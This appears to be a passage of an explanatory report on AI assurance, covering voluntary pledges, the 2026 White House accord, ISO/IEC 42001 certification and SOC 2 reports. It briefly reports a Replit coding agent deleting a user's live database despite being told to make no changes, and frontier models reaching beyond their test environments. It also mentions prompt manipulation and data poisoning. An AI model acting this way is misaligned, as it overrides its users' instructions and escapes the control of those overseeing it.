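# Industry assurance for AI deployments: how pledges, certificates and outside audits work, and whether they reduce misconduct

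## What AI assurance is and what misconduct it is meant to prevent

AI assurance means checking claims about an AI system, or about the company that runs it, against stated criteria and reporting the result so that others can rely on it. The term comes from accountancy and is also used in cyber security and quality management, according to the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024). Most of the companies concerned are deployers, meaning organisations that use AI on customers, workers or the public, whether or not they built it. They sign public pledges, buy certificates and hire outside firms to audit them, and in a few places the law requires them to. Developers, which build AI models and systems, do much the same, and a developer that runs its own system is also a deployer.

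### One employer, one piece of software

An employer that receives thousands of job applications might buy software from a vendor to sift them. The vendor says the software treats applicants fairly. A rejected applicant, the regulator who enforces discrimination law and the employer would all like to know whether that is true, but none of them is well placed to find out alone. The applicant sees one decision, and the regulator sees complaints. The employer may be held responsible for what the software does, but it cannot see how the software works and rarely looks at the applicants who were screened out.

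In one such dispute, Derek Mobley sued Workday, a supplier of human-resources software, in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He alleged that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before any employer considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026). Workday must face claims that its software screened out applicants at other companies (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). A ruling of that kind lets a case go ahead without deciding whether the software discriminates.

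Assurance involves three parties: one who makes a claim, one who checks it and one who relies on the result. Accountants call them the "responsible party", who answers for the thing being examined, the "practitioner", who examines it, and the "intended users", who rely on the report. These terms appear in the international standard for checking claims other than financial statements, published in Malaysia as the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022). When an employer buys hiring software, the vendor makes the claim, an auditor checks it and the employer relies on the report. The employer then makes its own claim when it tells applicants and the regulator that its hiring is fair. A report that the vendor ordered for its customers may contain little about how one employer has set up the software, which is what the applicant needs to know.

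It also matters who does the measuring. In what accountants call an attestation engagement, the vendor calculates how often the software passes each group of applicants, and the auditor checks the figures. In a direct engagement, the auditor calculates those rates from the records.

### Audit, evaluation, certification, accreditation

People often use "auditing", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, and the words risk losing their meaning, according to *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US civil-liberties group. The hiring software example is enough to show how they differ.

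An evaluation measures how a system behaves, without determining whether that behavior is good enough. For example, someone might feed the software 10,000 old applications and record what share of each group it passes. In *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US standards agency NIST, Carnahan and Phelps (2018) write that tests in general give information about whether something meets a requirement, but not a formal statement that it does.

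An audit compares evidence with written requirements, called criteria. For the hiring software, the auditor might check the test results and the vendor's records of who changed the software and when against a rule such as a maximum gap between groups. A third-party auditor is independent of both the company being audited and the people who will rely on the result.

Accountants use "audit" more narrowly. *Frequently Asked Questions International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000* (2025), by staff of the IAASB, the board that writes international auditing standards, treats an audit as the kind of assurance that concerns financial statements and other historical financial information. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) instead describes audits as mostly coming after deployment, focusing on outcomes and being somewhat punitive, while assurance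 runs through a system's whole life, examines both process and outcomes, and tries to improve them. The paper acknowledges that other researchers apply "audit" to much of what it calls assurance. The plainer usage, in which an audit is one way of doing assurance, seems safer.

Certification adds a formal statement that a vendor, its process or its product meets a standard. An outside body issues the certificate on the basis of tests or an audit. A product certificate would cover the software, whereas a management-system certificate, such as one under ISO/IEC 42001, covers how the vendor organises its work and does not require the software to reach any particular level of fairness. The term "ISO-certified" is also imprecise, because ISO only publishes the standards and separate certification bodies issue the certificates.

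In accreditation, a higher body examines a certifier or auditor and recognises it as competent and impartial. Accreditation is not compulsory, and ISO tells buyers that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable. Carnahan and Phelps explain that accreditation bodies, which have no higher body above them, declare their own compliance with the standard for such bodies and assess one another.

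### How independent, and how sure

A vendor that tests its own software and publishes the result is doing a first-party check. If an employer tries the software before signing a contract, that is a second-party check, because the employer has a user's interest in the product. A third-party check is done by someone who has neither the provider's interest nor the user's.

First-party checks are useful because the vendor has access that outsiders seldom get and can look for faults before they harm anyone. Carnahan and Phelps write that a supplier's own declaration is generally enough when the consequences of a defect are minor, when there are suitable penalties for selling a defective product, or when the product can be taken off the market. Hiring software fits these conditions poorly. A lost job is not minor, and an applicant who never learns that software made the decision has no reason to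 complain, so even a stiff penalty may never be imposed.

Independence also comes in degrees. Bogen looks at who controls which systems the examiner sees, what questions the examiner may ask, and whether the findings become public. An outside firm that the vendor hires, briefs and binds to secrecy is still formally a third party, but the applicant has less reason to trust it than the term suggests.

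Accountants grade certainty separately from independence. "Reasonable assurance", the level of an ordinary audit of company accounts, is high but not absolute. The auditor gathers enough evidence to give an opinion, for instance that the vendor's figures on selection rates are correct in all material respects. "Limited assurance" is substantially lower. The examiner does less work and reports only whether anything suggested that the figures are materially wrong. A hurried reader can easily mistake a report that nothing was found for confirmation that the figures are correct.

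For the hiring software, limited assurance might involve interviewing the vendor's engineers and recalculating one month's totals. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would probably have to trace a sample of applications back to the raw records and make sure that none were missing, because under the accountants' standard an omission is a misstatement, just as a wrong number is. According to the IAASB, most jurisdictions that require assurance of companies' sustainability reports, or are moving to, start with limited assurance and plan to raise the level later. A similar path would be natural for AI, provided that the reports state plainly which level they give.

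Auditors try to keep "engagement risk" low, which is the risk of reaching the wrong conclusion when the information is materially wrong. If an auditor makes this mistake and gives a favourable report to a company or system that does not meet the criteria, the result is a false pass. If auditors cannot get the evidence they need, and a qualified report would not be enough, the standard requires them to decline to give a conclusion or to resign where the law allows it.

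Assurance depends on good criteria. The UK government says that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". The IAASB wants criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable.

### What deployers do wrong

Misconduct here means that what a company does through its AI, or says about it, breaks the law, the company's own public promises or a standard it says it meets. This includes discrimination, as Mobley alleges, and false claims about what the AI does. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against DoNotPay, a subscription service that had advertised a "robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had not tested whether the service's output matched a human lawyer's, and the company settled.

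Companies also misuse personal data. Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, settled with the FTC in 2021 over allegations that it misled users about its use of facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. Harm to vulnerable users is more serious. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI, alleging that her 14-year-old son's long attachment to one of its characters contributed to his suicide.

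The newest kind of misconduct concerns agents, which are AI systems that take actions as well as produce text and can exceed the authority they were given. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, who had told it to make no changes. Replit's chief executive acknowledged the deletion and called it unacceptable. An agent's mistake becomes its deployer's misconduct when the company promised limits it had not built or let the agent act where the law forbids it.

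These failings leave different kinds of evidence, so it is hard to catch them all with one audit. Discrimination usually shows only across many decisions, so an auditor needs data on whole groups. A false claim about performance is easier to expose, because the auditor can test it. Misuse of data may be invisible from outside, so the auditor may need access to the company's records. Harm to a troubled teenager can build up over months of conversation, which a short test cannot reproduce. For an AI agent, the evidence is mostly in its permissions and logs.

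### From the promise to the consequence

An assurance scheme has up to six parts, each of which depends on the ones before it. In the hiring case they look like this:

1. **Promise.** The vendor or the employer claims something that another person could check. "We are committed to fairness" does not qualify. "The software passes men and women at nearly equal rates" does.
2. **Standard.** Somebody writes down what "nearly equal" means, for which groups and over what period.
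3. **Test.** Somebody runs the software, or collects its past decisions, and measures.
4. **Auditor.** An examiner judges the evidence against the standard and reports.
5. **Regulator.** A public body requires the audit, reads it, supervises the auditor or does its own checking. Many voluntary schemes have no such body.
6. **Consequence.** The vendor loses a customer or a certificate, or the employer pays a fine, or nothing happens.

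An assurance scheme is only as reliable as its weakest part. Carnahan and Phelps make a similar point about product safety, where a gap or incompetence in any one activity can undermine confidence in the whole. In their example, a standard that covers a coffee pot's cord but not its heating element cannot show that the pot is electrically safe, however careful the laboratory. The same problem can arise in hiring. Mobley's complaint alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability, but an auditor following a standard limited to sex and race, as in New York City's compulsory audits of hiring software, could truthfully report a pass without examining age or disability.

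A strong link can sometimes make up for a weak one, but it can't replace one that is missing. For example, a supplier's own word may be acceptable when penalties are heavy and recalls are quick. But even an excellent audit gives a company no reason to change if the company is willing to ignore the findings and faces no consequences for doing so.

A scheme that detects misconduct does not necessarily reduce it. Auditors may find bias in a vendor's hiring software and report it, but applicants are no better off if the vendor ignores the report. An audit can also reduce misconduct even when it finds nothing, because a vendor who knows it is coming may fix the software beforehand. Audit results are therefore hard to interpret. If fewer companies fail from one year to the next, conduct may have improved, the auditors may have grown lenient, or the worst companies may have dropped out.

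Bogen distinguishes informing, evaluating and communicating from changing what companies do, and observes that nearly all the goals people set for AI assessment assume it will somehow lead institutions to reduce the risks it finds, though people have very different ideas of how. Evidence on whether assurance detects problems is easier to get than evidence on whether it changes what companies do. Kim and colleagues tried their own assurance method on a document-tagging tool at a large private firm and a housing-allocation tool at a public agency, and interviewed six experts about it. They found early signs that the method can uncover problems specific to a system, but say that longer and larger studies are needed to establish its lasting effect.

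### The market, and why governments want it

The fullest figures for the size of the AI assurance industry come from Britain. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) estimated in *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) that 524 firms supplied AI assurance goods and services in the country, with about 12,600 employees and £1.01 billion of gross value added (the value of what firms produce, less what they use up in producing it).

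Only 84 of the firms specialise in AI assurance, and they account for £0.36 billion of the £1.01 billion total. The largest group is 225 AI developers. Another 182 are diversified firms, and 33 are companies that adopted AI and do the work in-house. Much of what the firms sell is consulting, training and software tools, and the accountants' standard expressly excludes consulting from assurance. The total therefore covers services that help companies manage AI, and independent checking is a smaller, unstated part of it.

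Forecasts are even less reliable. DSIT's 2024 analysis estimated that the market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035. Ten months later, the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) raised that estimate to more than £18.8 billion, if barriers to AI adoption fall.

Governments want businesses to do this work for several reasons. British ministers stress growth, because firms and consumers who trust AI will use more of it and because assurance is itself an industry that can export. Britain also leaves AI largely to its existing regulators, sector by sector, and assurance gives them a way to monitor compliance while companies keep innovating. Companies need the help too, since in DSIT's survey of 1,347 business leaders, only 44% felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI complied with existing UK rules.

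American interest has grown too. In September 2026, CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* listed state laws, federal bills, executive action and calls from industry, all aimed at more outside assessment of AI. It also warned that a badly designed scheme could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public.

The British government promotes the AI assurance market, so it is not a fully detached judge of it, but it has been fairly candid about the market's quality. DSIT cited a review by the World Privacy Forum, a research group, which found that 38% of the AI governance tools it examined mentioned, recommended or used faulty metrics that could cause harm. The government said in its 2025 roadmap that the quality of the services on sale was still unclear. Some certificates of competence in AI assurance existed by then, but none came from a body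 accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service.

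## Voluntary commitments and how far companies keep them

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company that no law obliges it to make. Governments like these promises because they can get one in weeks, and companies like them because they keep control of the details. In theory, a pledge changes conduct because customers, journalists and researchers can compare what the company does with what it promised. A company that broke its promise would then lose business or reputation, or a regulator would treat the broken promise as deception.

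Each step can fail. Suppose a vendor of hiring software promises to "test regularly for bias". The wording is so loose that the vendor could keep the promise by running 50 old applications through the software once a year. If the promise has no deadline, the vendor can always say that testing will begin soon. If the vendor publishes nothing, a rejected applicant cannot tell whether it tested and found no bias or never tested at all. Even if a newspaper establishes that the vendor never tested, employers who choose software on price may keep buying it.

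Vagueness probably weakens voluntary commitments the most, because the later steps depend on someone being able to prove a breach. Even a regulator with the power to punish false promises has to prove that a promise was false.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, write that a public pledge can create the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. They also see advantages in pledges, which let companies try different ways of meeting a goal, think about more than legal risk, and follow one approach across countries with different laws.

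### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

Two of the commitments concerned the safety of products. Companies would have people inside and outside the firm attack their models to find dangerous faults (red-teaming), and would share information about risks with governments and one another. Two more concerned security. Companies would protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and would let a thief run it, and would reward outsiders for reporting weaknesses. The remaining four concerned public trust. Companies would mark AI-generated sound and images, report what their models can and cannot do, research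 risks to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

The commitments were non-binding and applied only to future models superior to those already available, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* pointed out at the time. In July the companies defined these as models more powerful overall than the industry's current frontier, and named GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. A company slightly behind its rivals could therefore have kept releasing models without the commitments ever applying to them. The September version closed that gap by comparing each new model with the company's own best model.

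Reactions were divided over whether weak pledges were better than none. In *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*, the Center for AI Safety strongly supported the pledges and hoped that binding rules would follow. A commentator in The Batch's *ChatGPT Performance Drifts, Apple Grapples With Generative AI* thought most of the pledges were so vague that the companies could declare success while doing little beyond what they already did.

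The text of the commitments partly supports the commentator. In the seventh, the companies "commit generally" to advancing privacy and protecting children, among other things. Wang and colleagues ask what would count as satisfactory progress on either. Moderating abusive images and monitoring small children's use of a chatbot both protect children, but in very different senses. The White House also didn't set up any way to monitor what the companies did or report it to the public. The companies meant the commitments to last until regulation covered the same issues. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the pledges.

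### Seoul, and two pledges about use

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments were better drafted. Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East made them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk from a model would become intolerable and explain how the company would keep risks below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

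The companies pledged to publish a framework by a set date, so outsiders could check whether they had. The number of signatories grew to 20, and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in 2025. Some signatories had clearly missed the deadline, and little happened to them.

The companies also chose their own thresholds and could revise them. OpenAI changed its framework in April 2025 so that it could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Its promise therefore depends partly on what the least careful developer does, though the policy may be sensible for a company facing competition.

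Disputes also arose over timing. Google released an experimental version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published safety documentation only some weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises about transparency. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. The signatories had promised to be open about their safety work but had not said how soon after a release they would publish it, so both positions were arguable.

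Pledges about how companies use AI are more relevant to most deployers than pledges about how companies build it. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, 20 companies signed an accord against deceptive AI content in that year's elections. The signatories included platforms that carry such content, such as TikTok, X and Meta, and companies whose tools can produce it. They clearly defined the content they were targeting as convincing AI-generated sound, video or images that fake the words or actions of candidates and election officials, or that mislead voters about when, where and how to vote.

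Their promises to act on it were weaker. They said they would "seek to" detect such content on their platforms and respond appropriately, and they set no common measure of success. As far as anyone has shown, no AI fake decided a major election in 2024, but it is hard to give the accord much credit for that without knowing what the platforms would have done without it.

The EU AI Pact, launched in September 2024 with more than 100 companies, worked differently because it prepared companies for a law. Signatories promised to plan for compliance with the EU's AI Act, identify which of their systems the Act was likely to treat as high-risk, and teach their staff about AI. These promises were modest, but companies had a reason beyond reputation to keep them, because they were early steps towards duties the Act would impose anyway.

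### The White House accord of September 2026

The most recent large pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" here is President Trump's preferred name for AI. The term usually means AI far more capable than people.

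The signing followed a run of incidents in which models from three of the signatories had reached beyond their test environments. The accord, a single page of text with a page of signatures, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models, meaning the most capable ones:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should also ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
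2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company corrects any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor, and ensures that the company corrects the problems they identify.

The arrangement is much like the way large listed companies supervise their financial reporting, but the accord has no equivalent of the rules and oversight that apply to financial audits. Securities law requires those audits, professional standards govern how auditors do them, and a public body inspects the auditors.

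The gap is widest at the third layer. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, observes that the accord does not define who is qualified to make the assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design its controls and ask it to examine only a few of them. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would presumably gain if companies had to use accredited assessors, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

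The accord also leaves the criteria largely to the companies, which agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. It does not specify whether the auditor must give reasonable or only limited assurance.

The accord is easier to check now than when it was signed. Stan (2026) reported on 6 December, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, that the companies would hire external auditors by 31 December and had set January dates for control standards and board reviews. By the new year, anyone will be able to ask each company to name its auditor. On this timetable, though, the companies will choose their auditors before they settle the standards, which is the wrong order if the standards are meant to determine who is competent to apply them.

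Supporters can argue that the accord was faster than legislation, since six companies agreed to outside audits in a page of text, whereas a statute would have had to pass both houses of Congress. A shared promise also reduces the risk that a company will lose customers by stopping to audit its model while competitors press on, if each company believes that the others will keep the promise. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump presented the accord as proof that an industry divided over safety could still govern itself.

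The accord could also serve as a draft for legislation. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), the signatories acknowledged that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, and the administration was considering giving them legal force. Amodei called the accord only "a start". If companies spend a year working out what an external audit of a frontier model involves, legislators will at least have an example to follow or avoid.

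One objection to the accord is that it rests on goodwill. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) reported that the signing came amid growing calls for tighter rules. A voluntary accord can weaken such calls by making the problem look settled. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, seemed to see it as settled when he said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The people involved therefore disagreed about whether the accord was a first step towards law or a substitute for it.

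Secrecy is another concern, because under the accord the external auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. A favourable report that only directors have read gives the public little reason for confidence. The administration had already faced this complaint about another voluntary scheme, a framework for government review of frontier models that supported an executive order of 2 June. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the advocacy group ARI and its allies urged Trump to publish the framework and objected to a confidential process. Without access to the framework, outsiders can hardly check whether companies follow it.

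The accord does not directly change anything for most deployers. An employer that screens job applications with software built on one of these companies' models has signed no pledge, and the accord mainly covers risks from hacking and weapons, not the unfair rejection of job applicants.

### Scoring the promises

Wang and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to find out whether companies keep such promises. They split the eight White House commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions based on their wording. For the promise to protect model weights, for example, they asked whether the company describes its cybersecurity practices for weights, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it.

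They then looked for evidence on all 16 companies in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024, leaving out leaks and press reports. Two of the researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of them, which is low for yes-or-no questions, and the whole team settled the rest. The researchers put much of the disagreement down to ambiguous wording in the commitments. Customers are unlikely to find it easier to judge whether a company has kept its promises.

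The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest at 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies scored highest, at 92%, on marking AI-generated sound and images and tracing their origin. Automatic points for companies that made no audio or image models raised that figure, but the eight that did make them still averaged 84%, higher than for any other commitment. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, at 17%, with 11 scoring zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but 17% fits the scores it describes.) They also scored low, at 34%, on rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses. That is more surprising, because a reward works only if people know about it, so companies have good reason to advertise one.

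These figures measure what companies disclose, and companies may do more or less than they disclose. A company that guards its model weights closely but keeps its methods secret, because describing them could help a thief, would score zero for weight security. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, the companies had promised to publish information only under the commitment on public reporting.

A company can also score well while acting in ways that undercut its promise. The researchers gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. To treat all the companies alike, they credited constructive steps even where a company's other conduct contradicted them. That rule is defensible for scoring, but a point shows only that a company did something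 relevant, not that children were safer as a result.

The scores also don't show that the pledges caused the good behaviour. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they would surely have done so anyway to sell them. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, and the researchers suspect that the early signatories already worked in ways that fitted the commitments. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, averaged 74%, against 41% for the rest. The Forum may help, since it publishes technical reports on carrying out such commitments, but its members are also the largest developers, with the most staff to write documents.

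Wang and colleagues want future pledges to state a precise goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also want pledges to fit the company, since a promise about model weights means little from a firm that mostly uses other people's models. Companies should then report what they have done, perhaps six months after signing, including what they would not have done without the pledge. The researchers find that a 2024 White House pledge against image-based sexual abuse already followed some of this advice.

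Other scorecards are broader. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, had outside experts grade eight developers for its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025, using published documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+. The survey makes the index less dependent on what companies choose to publish, but the companies are still reporting on themselves. The grades also cover safety practice as a whole, including much that no company had promised.

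### The chemical industry's experience

To find out whether a pledge changes conduct, researchers need a measure of conduct that does not come from publicity, and a group of companies that did not sign to compare with those that did. Researchers studying the American chemical industry had both, but neither is available yet for AI.

In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded at the end of the decade with Responsible Care, which it made a condition of membership. Members accepted a set of principles and six codes of management practice, on matters such as preventing pollution and handling chemicals safely. They reported their own progress to the association, and no outsider had to check it. Meanwhile, a new federal law required plants to report how much of each listed toxic chemical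 they released, whether or not their owners belonged to the association.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox used those reports to compare emissions between 1987 and 1996, weighting each chemical by its toxicity and adjusting for each plant's size and line of business. Dirtier companies, which had the most to improve, were more likely to join. But members did not clean up faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because a company can benefit from the group's reputation while leaving the effort to others.

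Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found a worse result in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Companies that join a programme may differ from those that stay out, so the economists used statistical methods to separate the effect of joining from those differences. Plants whose owners took part raised their toxicity-weighted air pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the gap equals roughly four years of reductions. One possible explanation is that membership reassured regulators and neighbours, which reduced the pressure to improve.

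However, in a companion study, also from 2013, the same economists estimated that taking part in Responsible Care reduced the likelihood of an accident at a plant by 69%. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and makes the news, while a steady release of chemicals costs it very little. The programme may have worked where companies already had strong reasons to follow it. If AI pledges are similar, companies will try harder to prevent a model from causing a public disaster than to find out whether it is wrongly rejecting job applicants without anyone noticing.

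In 2005 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, began requiring members to have independent auditors certify their management systems and re-examine them every three years. Certification did not limit what a plant could emit. Both pollution studies use only data from before the change, so they show how the pledge performed without outside audits, but not how much the audits improved it.

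## Certificates for companies that use AI

The main certificate for companies that use AI covers management and not results, as did the certification that American chemical companies needed from 2005. It is based on ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023 and open to organisations that develop, supply or use AI. A retailer that has never trained a model can therefore hold the same certificate as a developer.

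### One retailer's route to ISO/IEC 42001

Suppose a retail chain uses AI in two places. A chatbot answers customers' questions about deliveries, and software from a vendor sifts job applications.

The retailer first chooses the scope, meaning the departments, sites and AI systems that the certificate will cover. BSI, a British certification body, advises companies to map where they use, produce or integrate AI, and whether they act as developer, provider, user or some combination. This mapping can be useful in itself, because a large company may well find tools that one department bought without telling the others.

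Next, the retailer does a gap review, comparing what it already does with what the standard requires. The main clauses require an AI policy, people with named responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and regular reviews by management. An annex adds 38 controls, such as recording where data came from, telling users what a system does and dividing responsibilities with suppliers. The retailer can leave out controls that don't apply to it, but must write down why.

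The standard requires two kinds of assessment. In the risk assessment, the retailer considers what could go wrong, such as a lawsuit over its hiring software, and how that might affect its own aims. In the impact assessment, it considers the consequences for other people, such as older applicants who lose the chance of a job. It then decides what to do about each risk, and a manager formally accepts whatever risk remains.

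After an internal audit and a management review, the retailer is ready for the certifier. *ISO 42001 Certification Process*, a guide from the compliance firm CertPro, gives typical times for each step that total 20 to 38 weeks, including four to eight for the outside audit.

That audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditor reads the company's documents to see whether it is ready. This takes a day or two, according to the consultancy Elevate Consult. In stage 2, the auditor checks whether the company does what its documents describe. For example, the auditor might pick one update to the hiring software and ask who approved it, what tests they ran beforehand and where they recorded the results. Stage 2 typically takes one to three weeks, according to *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework* by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

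The auditor reports any failures to meet the standard, known as nonconformities. The retailer must correct serious ones before it can get a certificate, but needs only a credible plan for correcting minor ones. Someone at the certification body who was not on the audit team then decides whether to issue the certificate.

The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit each year and a full audit for renewal. A surveillance audit takes about a third as long as the first review, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. The auditor focuses on whether the system is working and rechecks only a sample of the annex controls. If the retailer stopped reviewing its hiring software a month after certification, the certifier might not notice for most of a year, or longer if the sample missed it.

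Certifiers have their own standard, *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (iTeh Standards, 2025), which covers how long an audit should take and how to suspend or withdraw a certificate. The standard appeared about a year and a half after ISO/IEC 42001, so the first certifiers had to work without it.

There are clearer figures for the number of certifiers than for the number of deployers that hold a certificate. The American accreditation body ANAB approved its first certifier for the standard in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an audit firm that gained the same approval the following May. A year later in Britain, seven certification bodies were close to completing accreditation with UKAS and 12 more were going through the process. The best-known certificate holders are technology companies that sell AI to others.

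### What the certificate leaves open

ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum for accuracy or maximum for bias, so the company decides how to test its systems and what result is good enough. The auditor checks that the company made those decisions and followed them. Suppose the retailer finds that its hiring software passes women at 70% of the rate for men. If the retailer has recorded the result, considered the legal risk and had a manager accept that risk, the auditor could find that its management system meets the standard. A careful auditor would ask whether the retailer had considered discrimination law, but would not rule on whether the software broke that law.

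It makes sense for a standard to check a company's process rather than set a maximum error rate. No single rate would suit a delivery chatbot, a credit-scoring model and a system that reads X-rays, and a standard with a rate for every use would take decades to write. Checking the process also catches companies that have never measured their systems at all. But the certificate doesn't include the results of a company's measurements, which a rejected applicant would want to know.

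The choice of scope can leave out even more. The retailer could include the chatbot and leave out the hiring software, which is much more likely to harm someone. It would then hold a genuine certificate from a competent auditor that didn't cover its riskiest system. Companies have a financial reason to narrow the scope, since an audit takes more work when more employees are in scope, as Elevate Consult notes. A narrow scope can also be sensible, for instance when a company wants to learn on one product before adding others.

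A website that says only "ISO 42001 certified" leaves out the certificate's scope, which buyers can check by asking for the document itself. Desai, whose firm issues these certificates, warns that when an assessment leaves out major risks, customers may mistake its limited findings for a wider endorsement.

An auditor can truthfully confirm that a company has procedures for managing bias while a court is still deciding whether its software discriminated. This happened with Workday, which Derek Mobley is suing over its hiring software. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed his age-discrimination claim to go ahead on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday denies the allegations. Later that year it announced that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and an outside assessment of its AI programme against NIST's framework for managing AI risks. The certificate doesn't contradict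 Mobley, who sued ten months before the standard existed, and his suit doesn't show that the certifier made a mistake.

### An accountant's opinion on controls

Many business customers ask their software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, which is an accountant's opinion on a company's controls over its information systems. Companies often call the report a certificate, but it isn't one. The accountant applies criteria from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body. The examination can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). Only security is compulsory, so a company can leave out processing integrity, which concerns whether a system does its work completely and accurately and is arguably the category most relevant to AI.

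For a Type 1 report, the accountant judges whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. If the hiring-software vendor claims that only five engineers can change its ranking model, a Type 1 examiner would look at how the vendor restricts access. A Type 2 examiner would also check who made a sample of the changes during the period.

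A full SOC 2 report describes the accountant's tests and any failures, so a careful buyer can learn more from it than from an ISO certificate. The accountant can give a qualified opinion, which means that some controls fell short. A vendor with a qualified opinion can still advertise its SOC 2 report, and buyers who ask only whether a report exists will not learn of the problem.

The present criteria contain little about AI. In October 2026 the AICPA published a draft with new points on AI governance, monitoring of models, training data, disclosure of AI-generated output and the risks of automated decisions. The draft also covers prompt manipulation, in which someone feeds a model instructions to make it misbehave, and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from. If the AICPA approves it, the new version will apply to examinations that start on or after 31 December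 2027, though accountants could adopt it earlier. The additions are "points of focus". Under the AICPA's existing criteria, these are guidance on what to consider, and a company does not have to satisfy every one. An accountant using the new version could therefore still examine whether the vendor monitors its model without deciding whether the model is fair.

### AIUC-1 and the tests on agents

AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents, requires tests on the agent itself. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also deals in insurance for agents. The Cloud Security Alliance, which helped develop AIUC-1, argues that older frameworks predate the widespread use of agents in business. A person can often catch an ordinary model's wrong answer, but an agent's wrong action may set off further actions in other systems before anyone checks it.

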